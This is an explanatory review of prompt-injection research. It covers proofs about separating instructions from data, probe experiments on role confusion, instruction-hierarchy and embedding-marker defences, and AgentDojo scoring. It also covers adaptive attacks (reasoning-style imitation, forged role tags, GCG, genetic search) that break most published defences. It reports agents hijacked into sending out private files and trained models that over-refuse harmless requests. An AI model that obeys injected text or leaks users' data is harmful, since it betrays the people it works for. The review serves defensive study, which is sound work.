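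Their measurements don't settle the matter either. They compared the hidden states of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages in five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance between the two groups peaked at 0.91 in layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by layer 31, which they interpret as substantial overlap throughout. But they used a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy, and two groups can be fairly close on it without ever coinciding. The user messages were also unrelated to the system prompts, so the texts differed in content as well as source.

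The result for raw embeddings does not cover models that mark each token with its source. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built models in which "send" has a different embedding in an email than in an instruction. Pant and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover this design. Most of the argument still applies, however, because the email feeds into the states that determine actions and training covers only some wordings. Attacks against these models also sometimes succeed. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) marks untrusted text by another method, and an attacker with full access to the model defeated its original version on 36 of 50 test items. A model can apparently have reliable information about who wrote a text and still follow the instructions in it.

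Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant would satisfy the property if it obeyed every injected request, however the attacker worded it. An assistant that never obeyed an injected request could still violate the property, for instance if a change of wording raised the chance of a harmless calendar lookup from 50% to 51%. Proving that nobody can guarantee the property therefore doesn't prove that nobody can prevent injection.

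The last step of the proof is also unsupported. Training can't guarantee that the model will treat unfamiliar wording correctly, and Pant and colleagues infer that it will treat some wording incorrectly. But a model may well behave correctly on text it wasn't trained on. The point about finite training doesn't depend on shared embeddings, and would apply to any system that learns from examples. The theorem doesn't demonstrate a failure in any particular model. Better evidence comes from experiments they cite, in which researchers found meaningless strings that made models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

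Even if a classifier must sometimes misjudge where a text came from, an attacker may not be able to exploit the errors. The 100 misjudged items in the example might all be harmless phrases like "thank you". Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models whose system prompt set strict rules for a financial service, and both models refused every time. The attacks did influence the length and framing of some replies, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly violate the property they defined.

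However, attackers choose their texts deliberately. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that if separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimizer to search for the cases where it fails. An average error of 1% is therefore compatible with both a negligible risk and an attack that works every time once someone has found it.

### Architectures outside the theorem

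Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude several kinds of system:

- **Separate encoders:** different components process trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface.
- **Typed attention or hard masks:** the architecture blocks attention from carrying untrusted text into the states that control actions.
- **External policy engines:** software outside the model decides on tool calls, routing and memory writes.

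They also exempt models with a permanent source tag on each embedding that users cannot write, which is how they classify *ASIDE*.

A hard mask offers strong protection but could make an agent much less useful. If emails can't affect the choice of action, the assistant won't check the calendar when a colleague proposes a meeting by email. Zhang and colleagues use a softer version, in which the model learns to attend less to external text. The agent stays more useful, but the protection is again a matter of degree.

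### Why ignoring instructions in data would not be enough

Under a common definition of separation, a model should never follow instructions in text marked as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this is too strict for many tasks, because an agent may need to learn how to use a programming interface from its documentation or follow an instruction on a web page to open a link. A better policy would have to identify new instructions in the data and decide which ones the agent may follow. Control-flow integrity does something similar for conventional programs, but agents have no equivalent policy, partly because users often make vague requests and expect the agent to work out the details.

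The definition is also too weak. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email, but an attacker has sent a fake one with a different account number. The email contains no instruction that the assistant should ignore, and the assistant does what the user asked, but the money goes to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this kind of attack as poisoning a tool's arguments. The attack closely resembles the data-only attacks on servers.

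Better separation of instructions from data can't prevent prompt injection completely because, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out, a model that acts on data has to produce output that reflects that data. According to the paper, separation would probably still stop a large share of prompt injections, if anyone can achieve it.

### What an impossibility proof can show

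*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similarly limited proof about wrappers that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. It proves that no such wrapper can do all three of the following: be continuous (give similar prompts similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe.

To see why, suppose that prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, that a prompt's risk equals its position, and that only prompts below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it can't make a sudden jump, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

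Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real systems. Real prompts consist of separate tokens and do not form a continuous line, and a filter that blocks a prompt outright makes the kind of jump that the theorem rules out. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, but it shows only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must sometimes rewrite two different prompts as the same one, which is hardly a serious drawback for a security filter. They say clearly that their results do not rule out protection through training, changes to the architecture, output filters or human review.

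Proofs like these can show that a type of defence can't be guaranteed to work, which is a good reason not to make it the only protection for a salary file. They don't measure how often the defence will fail or how much effort an attack will take. For example, a model that obeyed one injected instruction in a million would fall short of perfect prevention, and so would one that obeyed half of them.

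Positive guarantees are easier to prove for software outside the model. Shkolnikov uses a small program that assigns each input a level of trust according to the channel it came through. There are only a few levels, so checking every combination is enough to prove that no untrusted input can change the operation or authorise an action, provided that the channel labels are correct and nobody has compromised the program. The proof doesn't cover the text the model writes, so Shkolnikov could only measure the defence there. It held in 94% of cases against a fixed set of attacks and 87% against adaptive ones.

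## Experiments on how models judge who is speaking

A transformer has to infer from context who wrote each token. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) concluded that models rely more on a text's style than on its role tag to do this, so text written in the style of a trusted role gains that role's authority. They call this role confusion and regard it as the mechanism behind prompt injection. Their experiments strongly support the claim that style matters, but don't fully establish that role confusion is the mechanism.

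### Role probes

Ye and colleagues distinguish five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. The reasoning role covers the working notes that many recent models write before they answer. Models normally act on the conclusions in these notes, so an attacker gains a lot if a model treats outside text as its own reasoning.

To measure how a model represents each token's role, the researchers used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, while the model itself stays unchanged. For each role, it multiplies the numbers in a token's hidden state h by learned weights w and adds up the results, plus a constant b. It then converts the five totals into probabilities that sum to 1:

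```
total(role)    = w_role · h + b_role
P(role | h)    = exp(total(role)) / sum of exp(total) over all five roles
```

The probability for the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, and the other roles have scores of the same kind.

Ye and colleagues trained these probes on ordinary web text instead of real conversations. For each model, they took 250 passages and wrapped every passage in each of the five tags. Because the words were the same under every tag, a probe could succeed only by detecting how the tag changed the hidden states. In real conversations, the style of a text almost always matches its tag. Text under a user tag tends to contain questions and requests, for example, so a probe could learn to recognise questions instead of the tag. The researchers also added filler text so that position in the context window would not indicate the role.

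### Style against tags

The first test used a single conversation about growing tomatoes, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues scored the same conversation three times and changed only the tags:

| Tags on the conversation | Average reasoning score of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text had a reasoning score of 3% and the assistant's answers 5%, so the probe could tell roles apart in dialogue even though its training data contained no dialogue. When all the text was under user tags, the reasoning text had a user score of only 2%. The probe was trained to detect tags but was responding to style, which suggests that tags and style change the model's hidden states in similar ways.

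The researchers then tested four open models on 200 conversations, this time putting users' messages under tool tags, as happens when an attacker hides a command in a web page. The messages still had average user scores between 76% and 88%, and their tool scores stayed below 20%. Style affected the scores much more than tags did, but tags had some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the tool tag raised the tool score from 4.1% to 19.5%, so Ye and colleagues' description of tags as essentially ignored is a little too strong.

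Position also affected how gpt-oss-20b judged who was speaking. Untagged text at the start of the context window had a system score near 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at token 100 scored about 5%. This may help explain why models follow the later parts of long system prompts less reliably.

### From role scores to attack success

Ye and colleagues also attacked six OpenAI models with text that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, the models complied at most 4% of the time with the requests alone or with standard attacks. The imitation raised average compliance to 60%, with rates of 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three. It also worked through tool results when agents had to summarise a web page. Most of the agents tried to send out a private file in 0% to 2% of cases with ordinary injections, and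 in 56% to 70% with the imitation.

To find out whether style was responsible, the researchers had another language model rewrite the imitations in ordinary prose while keeping their arguments. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. A more detailed test on gpt-oss-20b changed individual features of the style:

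| What the rewrite changed | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five such phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All features of the style | 20% | 10% |

Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. These attempts included both original and rewritten imitations, so the trend partly repeats the result of the rewriting test.

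An experiment by Ye and colleagues with ordinary agent injections avoids this problem by keeping the attacker's command fixed. They placed the command in 212 templates, some of which labeled it as coming from the user or another role, and ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b using ten Wikipedia pages. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that labeled the command as coming from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score.

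Those templates might have worked well for some other reason, so the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for the claimed role. The user score still predicted success, at least for this command and this model. For a command presented as the assistant's text, the regression predicts a success rate of about 10% with a user score of 0 and about 70% with a score of 0.5.

### What the probes can and cannot show

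Probes need access to a model's hidden states, so Ye and colleagues could probe only open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Role confusion is a plausible explanation for their attacks on the GPT-5 models, but they did not measure it in those models. The evidence linking user scores to agent attacks comes from gpt-oss-20b alone.

Even where the score predicts an attack's success well, it may not cause that success. A more direct test would alter the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the attack still worked. The rewriting test comes closer to this than the correlations do, because it shows that changing the style changes the outcome. But style may not affect the outcome through the model's representation of roles. For example, ordinary prose might make a harmful request easier for the model to recognise.

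The probes may also miss information the model has. For *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues trained a different probe to separate instructions from data, using prompts designed to rule out simple clues such as individual words. The probe became reliable after several layers in an ordinary model with special tokens around each block. A model could therefore represent the source of a text fairly well and still respond mainly to its style.

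There is also evidence that role tags influence models' behaviour. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that training teaches models to give more weight to text under privileged tags. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) cites a test of attacks containing forged role tags. Attack success on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5% when the characters in the tags were replaced with look-alikes. The look-alikes gave the model different tokens, so the original tag tokens apparently contributed a good deal to the attack's success.

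In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI tested an adapted role probe on two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing would give 50%. The probe reached 82% on Qwen3.6 and 80% on Gemma 4 for successful attacks, compared with 63% and 76% for failed ones, which supports a link between role scores and attack success. But the probe measured resemblance to system text, whereas Ye and colleagues used user and reasoning scores, and Gupta and Tembey say their study is not a strict reproduction. A method that measures how far attention moves away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 95% and 89%.

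### Training models to respect an instruction hierarchy

If models rely too much on style, developers can try to train them to give more weight to the source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), ranking system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

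The researchers created training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. To cover web pages, they trained another model to insert distracting instructions into search results, then trained the first model to give the same answer it would have given without them.

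This training teaches the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this rule needs refinement.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without training on the hierarchy examples. The training improved robustness most against attempts to extract the system message, by 63%. Robustness also improved by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than web browsing. The trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke this mistake. Wallace and colleagues also expected powerful attacks to keep working.

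Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist attacks by memorising familiar patterns, without correctly perceiving roles. The improvement on unfamiliar attacks counts against the simplest version of this view, since the model had learned something that carried over to them. But role confusion can survive hierarchy training. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads of Security* that gpt-oss-20b, the model in which Ye and colleagues documented role confusion most thoroughly, had already received such training.

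Later work has mostly tried to improve the training examples. In *IH-Challenge*, another OpenAI project, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can appear to respect the hierarchy simply by refusing too much. They trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and generated new attacks during training. The model's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of general ability. It also reached the top of an internal test of agent injections, though that test was static.

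*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of text-processing instructions and runs code to produce the response to each. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and gives more weight to serious violations. Both approaches still train a model to respond correctly to ordinary role tags.

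### Marking data in the embeddings

*ASIDE*, one of the designs outside Pant and colleagues' theorem, gives the model a separate marker of source that an attacker can't write into an email. The harness labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It does this by splitting the embedding into pairs of numbers and changing each pair as follows:

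```
(a, b)  →  (−b, a)          for example  (3, 1)  →  (−1, 3)
```

The rotated embedding is the same length as the original and at right angles to it. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to use the new embeddings. Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to versions that used special tokens and a prompt, instead of the rotation, to mark the data.

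Rotation raised the separation score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, mostly with little change in usefulness. Average attack success also fell on four tests of indirect injection:

| Test | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar type of task | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar type of task | 45% | 36% |

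The averages include some failures, such as on the last test, where attack success against Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. Results for direct injection were weaker, with gains of about 9 points on two tests, under 3 on another and none on the fourth. One of the two larger gains was on TensorTrust, and *Semantic Overlays* reports three defects in the software that ran this test for *ASIDE*.

Zverev and colleagues also changed the marker directly. They replaced an injected request's data embeddings with instruction embeddings and left its text alone. The model then carried out the request almost twice as often. This is better evidence of cause than a probe reading, because only the marker changed. It shows that a model trained with such a marker uses it, but not how an ordinary model judges roles.

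The type of marker seems to matter too. An older design, Instructional Segment Embedding, adds a learned vector to each data embedding. In the same experiments, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at first, but in later layers only about as well as in an ordinary model. The design barely reduced indirect attacks on average.

### Tests on agents

The *ASIDE* experiments used single exchanges without tools. In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues, including three of the *ASIDE* researchers, applied the method to gpt-oss-20b and tested it on agents. The modified model completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, and almost none in three other benchmarks, because it usually failed to write usable tool calls. It also did worse than the original model on questions that came with worked examples. With five examples, it scored 52.1% on MMLU-Pro,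 a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while the original scored 68.3%. Without examples, the two scored almost the same.

This means that *ASIDE* is not yet a practical defence for agents, though it does not overturn the original findings, which covered a simpler setting. Shilov and colleagues suspect that retraining the whole model on short, single exchanges damaged abilities that those exchanges did not exercise, so the rotation itself may not be the cause.

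Their alternative, *Heads of Security*, keeps the original model's weights fixed and adjusts its attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on the context window in different ways. The method gives each head learned gates that control how much it draws on trusted and untrusted text. Suppose a head gives equal attention to the user's request and an email, and its gates multiply these amounts by 1 and 0.1. After rescaling, the request gets 91% of the attention and the email 9%. Another head's gates can leave its attention to the email unchanged, so the assistant can still summarise it.

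The gates for gpt-oss-20b contain only 18,432 trainable parameters, while *ASIDE* retrains all 21 billion. The gated model scored 67.2% on the same MMLU-Pro test, close to the original model's score, and kept most of its ability to use tools. It also resisted adaptive attacks better than the original.

*Semantic Overlays* also keeps the original weights. In every layer except the first, small trained components change the hidden states of text that the harness has marked as untrusted. On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the separation score from 24.3% to 98.8%, though the test resembled the overlay's training data, which probably helped. In AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of static attacks from 12.8% to zero, while performance on ordinary tool-use tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original. Further training on attacks reduced the success rate to 14% for an attacker with full access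 to the model.

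## Attack tests of defences that rely on the model

Common in-model defences leave the model's architecture unchanged and rely on prompting, training or a classifier. Many cut the success rate almost to zero on fixed sets of attacks, but most of those later tested against adaptive attackers failed.

### Delimiters and repeated requests

The simplest defences change only the prompt. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two of these. In a form of spotlighting, the harness puts delimiters around every tool result and the prompt tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. In the inbox example, spotlighting would put the attacker's email between delimiters, and sandwiching would repeat the request for a summary after it.

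Models can ignore delimiters, just as they can ignore role tags. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The attack succeeded 45.7% of the time with spotlighting and 46.2% without it. Sandwiching reduced the rate to 17.4%.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is based on parameterised database queries. An application sends its instructions and data separately to a front end, which joins them with separators made of reserved tokens. The front end also deletes those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge a separator in an email.

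The researchers then trained a model to use this format. Some training examples had instructions only in the proper place, while others also had an instruction in the data, where the correct response was to ignore it. Unlike a database's parser, the model has merely learned to treat the text after a separator as data.

In tests on Llama, hand-written attacks succeeded against StruQ less than 2% of the time. The researchers also tried two automated attacks that the training examples did not include. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one language model keeps rewriting the attack and another scores how close each version came to succeeding. StruQ cut TAP's success rate from 97% to 9%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the target model's gradients to find a string of tokens that produces the attacker's output. StruQ cut GCG's success rate only from 97% to 58%. Chen, Piet and colleagues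 wrote that the system was "not yet fully secure".

SecAlign, a later method, uses preference training. For each input that contains an injection, the model sees both a correct answer and a hijacked one:

```
StruQ:     raise P(correct answer | request, data with injection)

SecAlign:  raise P(correct answer | request, data with injection)
           relative to P(hijacked answer | request, data with injection)
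```

StruQ trains the model on examples of what to do, and SecAlign adds examples of what to avoid. Its successor, Meta SecAlign, is meant for agents. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is also a trained defence.

### Classifiers and hidden checks

A classifier screens what the agent's model reads, without changing the model itself. Typically, the classifier is a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known injections, and it labels each tool result as safe or unsafe. If it labels an email unsafe, the harness discards the email or stops the agent.

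Classifiers can be very good at recognising familiar attacks. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a classifier called PromptGuard stopped every attack that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. But attacks that used knowledge of the agent's tools still succeeded 31.2% of the time, compared with 41.9% with no defence. Discarding whole tool results also removes information the user needs. Under the attacks that PromptGuard stopped completely, the agent finished 19.5% of its users' tasks, down from 46% without the classifier.

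Other detectors rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails, the text has probably influenced it, so the detector flags the text. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. The second run should not include a call to send the salary file, so if it does, an email probably caused the call.

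### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, puts an agent in a simulated environment with working tools. Within each environment, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
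| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These numbers are for the 2024 version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a total of over 900 pairs, so results from different papers may not cover the same tasks.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks how many appointments they have today. One attacker goal is to make the agent send a security code to an outside address. The benchmark puts the injected text where an outsider could plausibly have written it and the agent will read it during the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailboxes and accounts to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might hijack the judge too.

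AgentDojo reports three rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

If the assistant summarises the inbox correctly but also sends out the salary file, the attack counts as a success and the assistant gets no credit for the summary. If it stops work as soon as it notices the injection, the attack fails, but the user's task is left unfinished. The definition of utility under attack used by He and colleagues does give credit for the summary, so an agent in their tests can score well on utility even when attacks often succeed.

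A model can have a low attack success rate because it fails to finish attacks, even when it doesn't resist them. One attacker goal in the travel tests requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. This attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o, often because the model completed only one of the two actions. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after accepting it.

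The wording of an attack also greatly affects its success. Against GPT-4o, an injection that addressed the user by the right name succeeded about 46% of the time, compared with 23% for one that used the wrong name. Choosing the best of four wordings for each pair of user task and injected task raised success by about another 10 percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore intended AgentDojo as a framework to which other researchers would add adaptive attacks, but many have used its built-in attacks as a fixed test. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their review used automated optimisation, but defences were still tested mainly on hand-written templates.

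### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored the defended model's responses, and used the scores to produce better candidates. Some attacks used gradients, some used reinforcement learning, and some used a genetic search in which a language model rewrote the most promising candidates. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

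They chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence. These are the results for nine of the ten defences that deal mainly with prompt injection:

| Defence | Type | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
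| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

In a different kind of test for the tenth defence, Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model do spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, or the reverse, without setting off the detector. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The two remaining defences were designed against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and they failed at least 96% of the time.

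AgentDojo's built-in attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Different fixed tests can give different results. In He and colleagues' tests on a small model, five fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting 29% of the time on average.

The successful attacks give some idea of why the defences failed. Many attacks on the trained models imitated system-level text, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a speaker partly by style. Many that got past the classifiers contained nothing obviously hostile and presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's task. A classifier strict enough to block such text would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

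Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. The human participants broke all of them, but a scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. Narisetty and colleagues overstate the result in their abstract when they write that adaptive attacks broke all twelve defences with success rates over 90%, since the rate for PIGuard was 71%.

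Two other groups reached similar conclusions about the trained defences, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Jia and colleagues adapted GCG to attack StruQ and SecAlign. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack's success against StruQ was about 1.00 on one benchmark and between 0.80 and 1.00 on another, compared with 0.88 and 0.46 against SecAlign. SecAlign's preference training therefore seems to have helped, though not nearly enough. Pandya and colleagues designed an attack around the models' architecture and broke StruQ, SecAlign and a successor in up to 85% to 95% of cases on unseen prompts.

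Jia and colleagues also tested Attention Tracker, a detector that had separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of the attacks on a different benchmark, and missed all of them after the attacker slightly changed the separators.

GCG requires access to the target model's weights, so an attacker can't run it directly on a commercial model whose weights are secret. The genetic search only requires submitting text and seeing the result, which any subscriber to the product can do.

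### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a small risk can grow quickly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive tool from the security company Gray Swan wrote the injections. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so these are not rates for the company's current products.

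If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, regardless of the target and of what had happened before, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

```
1 − (1 − 0.047)^n

n = 10:    1 − 0.953^10   =  38%
n = 100:   1 − 0.953^100  =  99%
```

The reported rates are lower, especially after a hundred attempts, so the attempts can't have been independent with equal chances. One likely reason is that some targets are harder than others. Suppose that 63% of targets give way 7.5% of the time on each attempt, and the other 37% never do. The average for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, and the model comes very close to all three reported figures:

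| Attempts | Reported | Equal, independent chances | Two groups of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

This doesn't prove that 37% of the targets were immune, because other explanations fit the three data points equally well. For example, difficulty might vary gradually from target to target, or the tool might have kept trying similar ideas, so that one failure made another more likely. A different attacker, or a thousand attempts, might have broken targets that were not broken here.

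The figures don't establish Narisetty and colleagues' claim that the failure rate climbs "toward certainty under repetition", since it may level off well below 100%. But an attacker doesn't need certainty when attacks succeed against 63% of targets. An assistant that reads new mail from strangers every day gives attackers repeated attempts, so a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to its safety.

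### Training on more attacks

If models fail against attacks they haven't seen, developers can find more attacks and train on them. They can automate the search by using reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which is rewarded whenever an injection works. They then train the agent to resist the successful injections. He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data for the agent.

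The tests used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and produced 4,282. Their injection counts were much closer against Llama-3.1-8B, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training had the model copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they attacked every trained model with three methods it had not seen, on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, and recorded the highest of the three success rates:

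| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests, but two of those three gaps were only one and two tasks. Only the first row shows a substantial difference, at 20 percentage points. If its two results came from separate samples of 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points. The gap would then be just under two standard errors, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers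 chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than one would expect on a random selection of tasks.

He and colleagues think the tools found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy the measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model identify the strategies in each collection and rate, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies accounted for a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving early. This supports the explanation, although nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

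Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward when an injection succeeds using a new strategy. It produced the largest collections, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, and models trained on them had the lowest attack success rates in all four tests. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, but if He and colleagues are right, adding more injections that use the same strategy helps little.

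### Keeping the agent useful

Training against attacks can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks before supervised training on RL-Hammer's collection and 15 after. Some of its apparent resistance to attacks may come from doing less overall.

PIPETTE tries to avoid this by training the agent to make two checks before each action: whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores the individual tokens that the agent writes. During training, the developer knows where the injection is, so the system can compare how likely the model is to write each token under two opposite hints:

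```
token score = log( P(token | told to ignore the injection)
                   / P(token | told to obey the injection) )
```

Suppose the assistant begins a call to open the salary file, and the file's name has a probability of 0.02 under the first hint and 0.5 under the second. The score is log(0.02/0.5), or about −3.2, so training discourages that token. Tokens in the inbox summary have scores near zero or above, so the agent can learn which part of its behaviour was wrong without learning to abandon the whole task. With the complete system, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, three more than before training.

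He and colleagues also tested the complete system on other models, using a genetic search with up to 248 attempts per pair:

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

Attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-20b on 37 of the 40 pairs, despite its instruction-hierarchy training. SecOPD is another method that trains the model to resist injections. When it was applied to Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks had an average success rate of 0.5%. The search had a success rate of 30%, but it covered only the 40 difficult pairs.

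These results are encouraging for PIPETTE, but the attacker was fairly weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time in this test, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against it with their own search attack in a different set-up. PIPETTE has not faced a test as demanding as theirs, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might achieve more.

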